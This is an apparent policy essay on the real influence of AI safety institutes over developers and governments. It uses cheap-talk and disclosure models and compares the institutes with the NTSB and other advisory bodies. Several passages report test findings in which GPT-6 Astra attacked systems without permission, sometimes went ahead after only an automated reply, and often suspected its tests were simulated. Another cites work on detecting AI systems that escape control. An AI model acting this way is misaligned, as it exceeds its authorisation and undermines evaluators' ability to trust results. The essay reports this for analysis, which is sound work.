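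OpenAI might have been right to release the model anyway. The institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block this sort of activity. Astra also often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. The institute accepted this, but noted that other models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

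In the terms of the release example, the alarm may have left OpenAI's estimate of the risk below its threshold for delay. The company may instead bear too little of the potential harm to respond, or the finding may have influenced it in private. The public evidence fits all three explanations.

The institute's post on 28 September doesn't seem to have changed the terms either. The next day OpenAI added to the card an appendix on "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Its change log for that month doesn't mention the institute's finding. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* claims that OpenAI suspended the launch of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the finding, but offers no evidence. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, attributed the suspension to OpenAI's own safety tests. The institute's result may have made the company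 look harder for the same problem, but that is a guess.

The finding may have been more useful to Astra's customers than to OpenAI. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, the attacks fell from 12% of runs to 0.4%. Anyone who gives Astra security work can take the same precaution by adding a sentence to the instructions. Astra also often asked for permission, which neither of the older models did, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. Such requests are therefore not a reliable safeguard if a script answers them. These lessons come from simulations with the normal protections off, but they are so easy to apply that even weak evidence should be enough to justify doing so.

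### The American block on Anthropic's newest models

In June 2026 the US government stopped the distribution of two frontier models, using a power that was not designed for AI. The law firm Mayer Brown explains the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. The department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without writing a rule for everyone. This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented.

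Although the order was about foreigners, Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. It kept its other models available. The department later let specific trusted partners have the restricted models. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) dates the end of the restriction to 30 June, 18 days after it began. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter to the company, in which he wrote that a licence was "no longer required".

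An American developer can release a model without permission only as long as the Commerce Department doesn't treat the release as an export. In practice, this gives the department a way to stop releases, though a clumsy one.

Without the letter, Anthropic would presumably have kept selling Fable 5. It is much less clear whose tests persuaded the department. The only detailed explanation comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do on certain cybersecurity tasks. It called the issue narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. When the department lifted the restriction, Lutnick cited an evaluation by its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. According to Fox Business'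 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. "Now" suggests something had changed since 12 June, perhaps the safeguards.

CAISI could have supplied the original finding or helped to check it, since it belongs to the same department as the bureau and its work includes finding ways around safeguards. But public accounts credit the bureau, and it is not known whether CAISI played any part. The case is therefore not evidence that an institute without regulatory power influenced an agency that has it, though it does show that such an agency exists and will act on the kind of finding institutes produce.

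The same kind of finding had different effects depending on who received it. Government testers told Anthropic about ways around its classifiers in 2025, and the company repaired the classifiers. Every customer lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks after Commerce Department officials came to believe that there was a way around its safeguards.

Good evidence would have been worth a lot to the department on 12 June. If Anthropic was right that the problem was narrow, a careful independent test might have spared its customers most of those 18 days. If the department was right, the test would have shown the company exactly what to fix and might have ended the restriction sooner. As in the release example, a test is worth most when the decision-maker is close to the threshold, and the department probably was, since it withdrew a worldwide restriction within three weeks of imposing it.

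The order may also have affected Britain's ability to test the models. Under its terms, Anthropic needed a licence to give UK AISI's British staff access to them. Unless the institute was one of the trusted partners, another government's decision would have ended its access.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Also in June, White House officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to people familiar with the matter. They were cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Officials also had CAISI take down its announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI continued to evaluate models and work with other agencies behind the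 scenes.

The halt affected some recipients much more than others:

| Recipient | What the halt changed |
|---|---|
| Developer of the tested model | Probably little, since it works with CAISI directly |
| US security agencies and the White House | Nothing lost; they gained more say over the findings |
| UK AISI | Probably little; it published a joint assessment with CAISI the following month |
| Other governments, including the EU's AI Office | Lost the published reports, and depend on what Washington chooses to share |
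| Independent researchers and rival developers | Lost the reports, and with them the chance to check CAISI's methods |
| Hospitals, banks and businesses choosing a model | Lost a comparison of models that no company had written |
| The public | Lost the reports |

The information stayed with developers, who already knew the most about their models before CAISI tested them. A hospital's managers may have only the developer's advertising to go on. Developers can still describe government test results in their own system cards, as OpenAI did with UK AISI's, but they decide what to include.

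The release example gives a rough idea of the loss. Of the 16.9 units that the test was worth there, 6 came from the hospitals' response and would disappear if the hospitals stopped hearing the results. The clearinghouse that the executive order created might restore some of that value by telling hospitals which weaknesses to patch.

Secrecy could make up for this if it made developers more willing to cooperate. In the example, the developer would have to heed the test 31% of the time instead of 20%. Some findings might also help attackers if CAISI published them, which is a good reason to withhold those details. But there is little sign that publication was deterring developers from cooperating. In the week of the executive order, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and it was among the companies that spoke to officials about preserving the centre's power.

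CAISI's findings have since reached the public at least once, when UK AISI published the two institutes' preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in July. The assessment found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. The White House may have approved publication as an exception because the result favours American models over a foreign one, or the halt may never have covered joint work. CAISI's own reports on how safely models perform had not returned by November.

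### The December warning

UK AISI continued to publish, releasing results on 1 December from Zero Energy, the hardest of the simulated company networks it uses to test hacking ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike the network on which the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos in April.

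The institute again published its findings too late to affect the release. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale two weeks earlier. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. The institute may have shared its findings privately with the company before the launch, but neither has said whether this affected OpenAI's decision.

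The Prime Minister heard the test result before he spoke to MPs on 30 November. It may have influenced his decision to set up a Cabinet committee on AI, but the institute's directors had also written to him about much wider risks, so it would be wrong to credit the test alone.

People who run computer networks had the most to decide. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of British intelligence that advises organisations on security, used the results to repeat its advice to them. It told them to repair vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and take old systems offline if they can't be patched. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the urgency was new but acknowledged that the advice was not.

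A warning can be valuable even if it contains no new advice, because evidence of greater danger can convince a hospital that precautions it already knew about are worth taking.

It is less clear how far this evidence should raise the estimate. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur describes a setup error that gave the models more access to the network's internal systems than the researchers had intended. The models had no passwords, but they in effect started as attackers already inside the network. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards. Haigh warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could go unnoticed by a capable security team.

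Even if British organisations do start patching faster, it will be hard to say why. The week before the results came out, a major AI-assisted attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and on the fifth day millions of benefit recipients still couldn't use many of its online services. The attack probably frightened more managers than a simulation could. The National Cyber Security Centre could find out more by tracking how long organisations take to repair known flaws before and after each of the institute's warnings, including warnings that don't follow an attack.

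## Why would anyone follow advice they are free to ignore?

Anthropic did not have to repair its safeguards when the institutes found flaws in them, and no hospital had to patch its software faster because GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated network. Since about 1980, economists have studied why people take advice they could ignore, mostly with companies in mind. Their models make fairly definite predictions about which of an institute's findings people will act on.

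### Real authority without the right to decide

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives often dominate the board and approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Each investigates and learns either everything or nothing about the projects. If the subordinate is informed, he recommends the project he likes best. If the superior is informed too, she ignores him and picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts his recommendation, which gives him real authority without formal authority. She accepts it because some projects are so bad that she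 would rather do nothing than choose blindly, while his choice is on average good for her.

Let E be the probability that the superior is informed and e the probability that the subordinate is. Let B be what her favourite project is worth to her, and α the share of B that she gets on average from his favourite. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose a minister is choosing how to respond to a new AI risk, and the best response is worth 100. She learns enough to judge for herself 20% of the time, her institute learns enough 90% of the time, and α is 0.7. The institute raises the value she can expect from 20 to 20 + 50.4 = 70.4, and she follows its recommendation 72% of the time.

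Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate gains real authority when his superior is overloaded or has to decide quickly. Ministers dealing with AI face both conditions. Burnham, for example, relied on a letter from UK AISI's directors before he spoke to MPs. But an institute that works through a minister can only influence what the minister has the right to decide, which in Britain does not include the release of a model.

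The minister and the institute must also have similar enough priorities. In the model, the superior always does at least as well by following the subordinate as by doing nothing, and Aghion and Tirole note that the result depends on this assumption. In practice, following advice can leave a minister worse off than doing nothing. Suppose the minister gains 100 from a recommended measure if the institute's priorities match hers and loses 80 if they don't. If she can't judge the measure herself, she should follow the advice only if the chance of a match is above 44%. A minister who cares mostly about growth might reasonably doubt that the chance is that high with an institute full of people worried about catastrophe.

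A developer's position is very different from a minister's. The developer has formal authority over the release, and it usually knows its model better than the institute does because it trained the model and used it internally first. If the developer is informed 90% of the time, the institute's advice determines the decision in at most 9% of cases.

That figure will vary with the subject. Government scientists may know which steps in making a nerve agent are hard, and a company may have no lawful way to find out. On questions like this, the institute could have as much real authority over a developer as it has over a minister. The record so far fits this reasonably well. Developers acted when the institutes found flaws they had missed, while OpenAI, which had plenty of its own evidence about GPT-6 Astra, released it on its own terms. But the repairs cost the developers much less than a delay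 would have, which could also explain the pattern.

The model also contains an argument for keeping institutes weak. Aghion and Tirole ask when a subordinate would volunteer information that helps his superior investigate. A better-informed superior overrules him more often, so if he usually knows what he wants, he will share only if their interests are very close. If he has the right to decide, he can share safely because he can ignore her suggestions. Similarly, a developer has a reason to keep quiet if a government with licensing power makes the decision, but can be open if the decision is its own.

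This is a good reason to expect voluntary institutes to learn things that a regulator wouldn't, but it assumes that sharing is always voluntary. A regulator with access powers, like the European AI Office, can demand documents that a developer doesn't want to hand over, though it may get less help in understanding them.

### Advice that the listener can't check

A listener can easily verify hard information but has only the adviser's word for soft information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much soft advice can convey when the adviser and the listener want somewhat different things.

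Suppose a model's danger is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the institute knows θ. The developer chooses a level of precaution, a, and wants it to match the danger, so its loss is (a − θ)². The institute counts the harm to everyone, so it wants a higher level of precaution, θ + b, and its loss is (a − θ − b)². Both sides know b, the institute's bias.

If the developer believed exact figures, the institute would inflate them. With a bias of 0.1 and a true danger of 0.4, it would report 0.5 to get the precaution it wants. The developer would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the institute would add 0.2. Because this would continue indefinitely, no exact figure is credible.

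A vaguer report can be. Let the institute say only "low" or "high", with the cut between them at c. After "low" the developer assumes the danger is halfway between 0 and c, and after "high" halfway between c and 1. The institute has no reason to lie if, when the danger is exactly c, it likes the two resulting precautions equally. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for an MIT course, gives the rule for placing the cuts in this case. With a single cut it reduces to:

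c = 1/2 − 2b

At a bias of 0.1 the cut is at 0.3, so the developer sets its precautions at 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the institute would like precautions of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. It prefers to say "low" if the danger is any lower and "high" if it is any higher, so both messages are honest.

At a bias of 0.25, the cut falls to zero, so there are no values left for the institute to report as "low". The developer then learns nothing, even though the institute knows the exact answer.

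| Institute's bias | Messages it can credibly send | Where the cuts fall | Developer's expected loss, as a share of its loss without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact figure | None needed | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | None that is informative | None | 100% |

Reassurance from a cautious adviser is stronger evidence than an alarm. At a bias of 0.1, an institute that leans towards caution says "high" 70% of the time, which raises the developer's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.65. It says "low" the other 30% of the time, which lowers the estimate to 0.15. UK AISI declines to call any system safe, so it gives up the message that developers would have most reason to believe.

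The theorem still holds, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2019) corrected its proof. Any advice of this kind can also fail because, if the developer has already decided to ignore the institute, the institute has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the developer is then right to ignore it. This can happen even if the institute and the developer want the same things.

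Other settings give more optimistic results. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy one at most. The seller always wants a sale, so the customer learns nothing from the seller's praise for both goods. But the seller can credibly say which is better, since he gains equally from naming either. In Wolitzky's example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An institute with a reputation for alarmism could likewise be believed when it compares risks. A developer who doubts that a model is as dangerous as the institute claims may still believe the institute when it says that the model's hacking skills are a bigger problem than its knowledge of pathogens.

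A second adviser can also help. If two institutes report separately, each has less room to exaggerate, because the other's report would expose it. The joint assessments that UK AISI and CAISI publish provide less of this check, since readers can't see where the institutes disagreed.

The strongest result comes from *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024), which studies a decision with many possible actions whose results are mostly unknown. It finds a stable outcome in which the expert gets exactly what she would have chosen with full authority. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the expert's bias and can correct for it. Here, he can't tell which way to move from the recommended action to get something he would like better, so changing it is a gamble. A minister facing dozens of possible responses to an AI risk seems closer to this case, while a developer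 deciding how long to delay seems closer to Crawford and Sobel's.

### Evidence that the listener can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this sort of advice with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a seller who can prove how good its product is may end up revealing everything.

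Imagine ten companies whose products have verified safety scores from 1 to 10. Each can publish its score or say nothing. If all of them say nothing, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the companies with scores of 6 or more gain by publishing. Buyers now assume that a silent company scores 3, the average of those left, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish. Then the company with 3 publishes, and then the one with 2. Only the company with 1 stays silent, so buyers can infer its score.

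Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for full disclosure. Buyers must know that the company has the information, and disclosing it must cost nothing.

Bias matters much less when recipients can check an institute's findings, because the institute could still choose which findings to report but couldn't inflate them. Whether a finding can be checked depends on who receives it.

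| Finding | Can the developer check it? | Can a minister or a hospital check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak or a software flaw | Yes, by repeating it | Only through the developer or another tester |
| How often a model misbehaves in a simulation | Yes, given the logs and the set-up | Only if the institute publishes enough for others to repeat the test |
| Skill at secret weapons-related tasks | Only staff with security clearance | Only officials with clearance |
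| That a model has no serious flaw | No | No |
| A forecast that AI may outrun human control | No | No |

The findings that developers have visibly acted on are in the top row. A company doesn't need to trust the institute's motives to see that a jailbreak works. The institute's most important claim of 2026, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, is in the bottom row, and its audience has to consider who is making it. The institute's staff know the technology unusually well, but the government raised their budget in the same autumn as the warning. A sceptic can fairly mention the money, though it doesn't make the warning wrong.

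UK AISI can let outsiders check more of its findings. It has released its testing software, Inspect, as open source so that others can run similar tests. Outside checks can't do much to support reassuring results, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning also applies to companies that refuse to be tested. Customers should suspect the worst of a developer that turned the institute away, but they usually don't know that it did. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to provide a model. Anthropic's apparent refusal became public only through a newspaper report. UK AISI could publish a list of the models it asked to test and the answers it got. It would not need a new law to do this, but it would have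 to be willing to annoy the companies.

### Can an institute afford to be harsh?

An institute takes a risk if it annoys the companies it assesses, because they decide whether it can assess them. Rost scores six forms of AI governance against standards from political theory and rates UK AISI as "failing" on the ability to correct what it oversees, partly because companies can stop cooperating whenever they like. The US government can also block British access, as the June order against Anthropic showed.

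Even an institute that cares only about the public could therefore have good reason to withhold a harsh report. Suppose it expects to test nine more models from the same company, and each test is worth 16.9 units, as in the earlier example with hospitals. If publishing the report raises the chance of losing access by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 15.2 units. The institute should then publish only if the report would do more than 15.2 units of good.

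Readers who understand this pressure will wonder whether a mild report means the institute held back criticism. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the institute could be biased towards leniency as well as caution, and readers may not know which bias is stronger. Experiments by Chung and Harbaugh suggest that telling people about an expert's incentives can improve communication but doesn't necessarily make the advice unbiased. Publishing the access agreements would help readers judge UK AISI's reports, but it wouldn't remove the pressure on the institute.

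There is little evidence that UK AISI has given in to this pressure. It was willing to publish an unflattering comparison between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, though only after the release. That timing suited OpenAI, but follow-up experiments may explain the delay. Outsiders can't tell what the institute has chosen not to publish.

The usual explanation is that companies want a credible outside verdict. A bank choosing a model has little reason to believe the developer's safety claims and more reason to trust a government tester's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicised their work with the institutes, and OpenAI asked for CAISI to have more resources. An assessor that never found fault would be no use to developers, so they have some reason to put up with criticism. They also get skilled testers for free.

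I think this reply is right about ordinary criticism but weaker for the cases that matter most. A company wants a verdict that is both credible and favourable. After a result bad enough to threaten a release, it would have much more to gain by leaving, and it can pay private testers instead. OpenAI paid private testers for GPT-6 Astra, alongside the institute's tests. UK AISI also won't declare a model safe, which is the verdict companies would most like.

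The institute also has alternatives to the access that companies give it. It can test a released model as any customer could, and it needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight one. It would lose the chance to test models before release and without safeguards, which is the testing that could affect a release, but it could still warn hospitals. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) proposes using conversation logs that users share, unexpected connections between systems, and mismatches between what an AI system reports and what it does to detect systems that escape human control. None of this needs the developers' cooperation, although the paper acknowledges that many of the most revealing records are private. It also calls for funding from outside the industry. UK AISI already has that, so it depends on companies for access, not money.

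The institute and the company would each lose something by walking away. The company currently loses less, because its customers may never find out that it walked away.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

Other bodies have spent decades giving advice they can't enforce. Three American ones are useful comparisons: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents; the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents; and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

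| Body | Can it compel evidence? | Does anyone have to reply? | Does it publish its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes | The Transportation Secretary, within 90 days | Yes |
| Chemical Safety Board | Yes | The heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Labor Department, within 180 days | Yes |
| Office of Technology Assessment | It relied mainly on experts and existing research | No | Yes |
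| UK AISI | No | No | In part |
| CAISI | No | No | Stopped publishing its own safety reports in 2026 |

The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page. It sends each one to whoever is best able to act on it, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a manufacturer or a trade union, and tracks it until it can close the case, which usually takes several years.

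People often cite the NTSB's record as proof that advice can work without force. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rates vary so little that they are probably cumulative since 1967, in which case one bad year would barely change them.

The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. The board closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient reports that it has finished and the board is satisfied with the result. It closes others because events have made them irrelevant or because it has issued a better one. A recommendation that an agency has rejected can stay open for years while the board keeps pressing for it. AIN's *NTSB* (2007) reports that 989 recommendations were still open when the overall rate was 82%. If that rate left them out and the recipients went on to refuse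 every one, it would fall to about 75%, which is still high.

In 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 88%. These counts can't be directly compared with the 131 recommendations it issued that year, because the board counts a recommendation once when it issues it and once for each recipient when it closes it.

The acceptance rate counts a small change to a manual the same as a new national safety system. In 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard, after part of its tail control came apart because a lock ring was missing. The NTSB asked the manufacturer to treat the ring as a single-use part and to clarify its maintenance instructions. The company did so, and the board closed three of its recommendations in April 2026. These changes were cheap, and the manufacturer already had a strong reason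 to prevent crashes.

The board has had much less success with expensive recommendations. After a head-on train collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, it began calling for systems that stop a train automatically when its driver misses a signal. Railways and regulators resisted for decades because of the cost. Congress required the systems in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

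Some recipients follow advice far more often than others. The aviation journalist Pimentel reported that the FAA said it and the NTSB agree about 80% of the time on what to do. Even so, the FAA left formal safety management programmes voluntary for charter airlines until 2024, years after the NTSB asked it to require them. According to Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), a journalism centre found that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations. That count may include many recommendations that are still open, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

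The response to the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan airport, which killed 67 people, shows both the strength and the limits of the NTSB's influence. In March 2025 the board urgently recommended keeping helicopters off a route beside the airport when certain runways were in use, and the Transportation Secretary acted immediately. A year after the crash, it issued 50 recommendations for wider changes. In July 2026, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps and that Congress had gone on holiday without passing a final bill.

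The NTSB differs from AI institutes in several ways that weaken the comparison. It arrives after a disaster, when the public wants action and there is wreckage to examine, while an institute usually warns about harm that hasn't happened. The NTSB also has a legal right of access. It lets manufacturers take part in its investigations but can remove them, as it did with Tesla in 2018 for releasing information too early, though Tesla said it had left by choice. Aircraft also fly for decades, so advice that takes ten years to adopt can still save lives, while the same delay would make most advice about a particular AI model useless.

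A high acceptance rate doesn't show what the advice was worth. The NTSB doesn't formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations, and some recipients would have made the changes anyway. In the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Homendy acknowledged that it is hard to measure success by accidents that didn't happen, a difficulty AI institutes share.

### The Chemical Safety Board

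Congress created the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in 1990, and it began work in 1998. It investigates explosions, fires and toxic leaks at industrial sites. It can't fine anyone or write rules, so it sends recommendations to the agencies that can, and to companies, states and the trade associations that write industry standards.

The US Chemical Safety Board's best-known investigation was of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The board urged BP to set up an independent panel to review its safety culture, and BP appointed one under James Baker, a former Secretary of State. Many of the dead had been in or near temporary trailers parked too close to the hazard, so the board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, for a standard on where to put trailers, which it published in 2007. BP and the association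 had strong reasons to listen, since the explosion had drawn national attention and both wanted to avoid something worse, such as stricter regulation.

The board had less success with combustible dust, which can explode when it builds up in factories. In 2006 it reported that dust fires and explosions had killed 119 workers over 25 years, and it recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, write a standard. The law required the regulator to respond but not to adopt the recommendation. In 2008 a dust explosion at a Georgia sugar refinery killed 14 people. The regulator started work on a rule the next year and dropped it in 2017.

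A duty to reply is still useful because it makes a regulator give reasons in writing, which a newspaper or a member of Congress can quote after the next accident. Parliament could require developers to reply in public to UK AISI's main findings without giving the institute any power over releases. This would make it harder for a company to stay silent, as would a published list of refusals.

Like AI institutes, the board advises private companies about dangers that the companies understand better than most outsiders. But the board differs in its access and timing. A refinery can't refuse the board's investigators after an explosion, and nobody disputes that the explosion happened.

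### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on scientific questions. The office produced about 750 reports before it closed, on subjects from missile defence to health care. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office.

Only Congress could act on most of the advice from its Office of Technology Assessment, and committees listened because they had asked for it. The office usually set out several options with their consequences instead of recommending one, which made its reports useful to members who disagreed. In 1983 it reviewed the evidence on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so, though trade unions had also campaigned for the ban, so it was not due to the office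 alone.

In some ways this resembles UK AISI's relationship with the Prime Minister more than its relationship with the developers. The office and its audience belonged to the same institution, and the people with formal authority had too little time to study the subject themselves. Aghion and Tirole would expect an adviser to have real authority under those conditions. But the office gathered its evidence differently from UK AISI. It didn't test products or depend on any one company's permission, and it could spend a year or two on a study, which is long enough for a frontier model to go out of date.

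Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and promised to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, closed in September 1995 despite support from members of both parties. Critics called it slow and said other agencies could do its work. Another likely reason for the closure is that the office had mainly served committee chairmen, who in the House had been Democrats for 40 years, so the new majority had gained little from it.

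An adviser that is useful to the officials it serves can still lose its position when they leave office. UK AISI is close to one Prime Minister, and the White House has already changed CAISI's leadership, name and publishing rules. Some of the 2026 proposals would establish UK AISI in law, which could secure its access to models but wouldn't secure its budget. Congress, for example, stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the act that created it.

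## What is the knowledge worth if regulation comes later?

UK AISI has money and staff but no legal powers, and Parliament could change that at any time. Someone could then act on findings that developers are now free to ignore. That possibility makes the institute's work more valuable today, by an amount that depends on how likely such a law is, when it would come, and how much of the institute's knowledge would still be useful by then.

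### Waiting in order to learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a stretch of wild land. If people preserve the land this year they can still build on it next year, but if they build now they can't get the wilderness back. If they will know more next year about what the wilderness is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that chance quasi-option value, and showed that losing it counts against building even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, showing that someone who treats the average forecast as certain will take irreversible steps too often.

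Releasing an AI model can be just as hard to undo, especially if the developer lets anyone download it. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit this year. There is an 80% chance that it is harmless and would bring 10 more next year, and a 20% chance that it is harmful and would cause a loss of 60 next year. By next year, an institute will have found out which it is.

| Plan | This year | Next year if harmless (80%) | Next year if harmful (20%) | Expected value |
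|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to recall it | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Release now, learn, recall it if harmful | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

Someone who forgot about learning would compare the first two rows and release the model now. (In the second row the model never comes out, because releasing it blindly next year would lose 4 on average.) Learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8, and this increase of 8 is the quasi-option value. Michael Hanemann's 1989 article *Information and the Concept of Option Value* explained that it measures how much the information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. The gain over releasing now is only 2, because waiting means giving up the 6 that an immediate release would bring.

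That gain of 2 is easily lost. Releasing immediately would be better if the chance of harm were below one in six. It would also be better with the imperfect test from the release example, which would reduce the value of waiting from 8 to 4.8.

The gain also exists only if somebody can delay the release. In Britain only the developer can do that, and it may weigh the benefits and harms differently. Suppose it keeps all the benefits and bears a share, s, of the harm. Releasing now is worth 18 − 12s to the developer and waiting is worth 8, so it will wait only if it bears more than 83% of the harm. Few companies would bear that much, so the model would still come out even if the institute already knew exactly what it will learn next year and told everyone.

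The last row is the most valuable because the public gets the model early and loses it only if it turns out to be dangerous. It depends on someone having the power to recall the model, as the EU's AI Office does, on the institute finding the danger before it does damage, and on the recall working. A recall would not work on a model that thousands of people have already copied, so release matters much more for open-weight models than for those a company runs on its own computers.

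### Knowing one model and knowing how to test

Most of what an institute learns about a particular model will be out of date before any new law applies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later. Both can break into the hardest of UK AISI's simulated networks, but their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. A minister who gained the power in 2029 to stop releases would have little use for a report on Sol.

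Suppose there is a 30% chance that a law gives someone the power to stop a model's use in the next few years, and a 10% chance that a given model is still in wide use by then. If a finding made about that model today would be worth 200 units if both happen, it is worth 0.3 × 0.1 × 200 = 6 units now. Open-weight models are more likely to stay in use because no company can retire them, so findings about them keep their value for longer.

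An institute's ability to test models keeps its value much longer than a single test result. That ability consists of people who know how to attack a model, software for running the tests, simulated networks, clearance to handle secret information, and working relationships with developers. Old results are also useful when there are many of them. One score from 2024 is little help in judging a model in 2029, but a regulator could use five years of scores on similar tests to see how fast a dangerous skill is growing and where to set a limit.

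We can value this ability by comparing two countries that pass the same law. One has an institute that can test models on the day the law takes effect. The other has to create one from nothing, and six models are released before it can test properly. Each of the six tests the first country can run in that time is worth 54.5 units, as in the release example, because the law lets somebody delay a model when a test raises an alarm. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the ability is worth 0.3 × 6 × 54.5, or about 98 units, today.

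Every number in that sum is invented, so it matters how far the answer moves when one of them changes.

| Assumption changed | Value of the ability to test |
|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| 10% chance of stopping powers | 33 |
| 60% chance of stopping powers | 196 |
| A new body would learn after 2 releases | 33 |
| A new body would learn after 12 releases | 196 |
| Each model has a 5% chance of a flaw instead of 10% | 36 |
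| The regulator acts on only half of the alarms | 49 |
| One chance in four that the institute closes or loses its staff first | 74 |
| Subtract 20 units for the cost of each test | 62 |

Because the terms are multiplied, errors in them compound. The value is only 11 with a 10% chance of a law and two missed releases, but 392 with a 60% chance and twelve missed releases. Adding the 98 to the value of today's voluntary tests would count some of the value twice. If a developer heeds advice 20% of the time, each test would be worth 10.9 units even without the law, so the law adds 43.6 per test and the total falls from 98 to 78.

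Six releases may be too few. If three companies each released a model every eleven weeks, a regulator that needed a year to learn its job would miss about 14. A new regulator could shorten that delay by hiring private testers or recruiting people from abroad, but UK AISI's early experience suggests that building such a body is slow even with plenty of support. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute, by then several months old, could not get access to some developers' models for the testing that was meant to be its main work.

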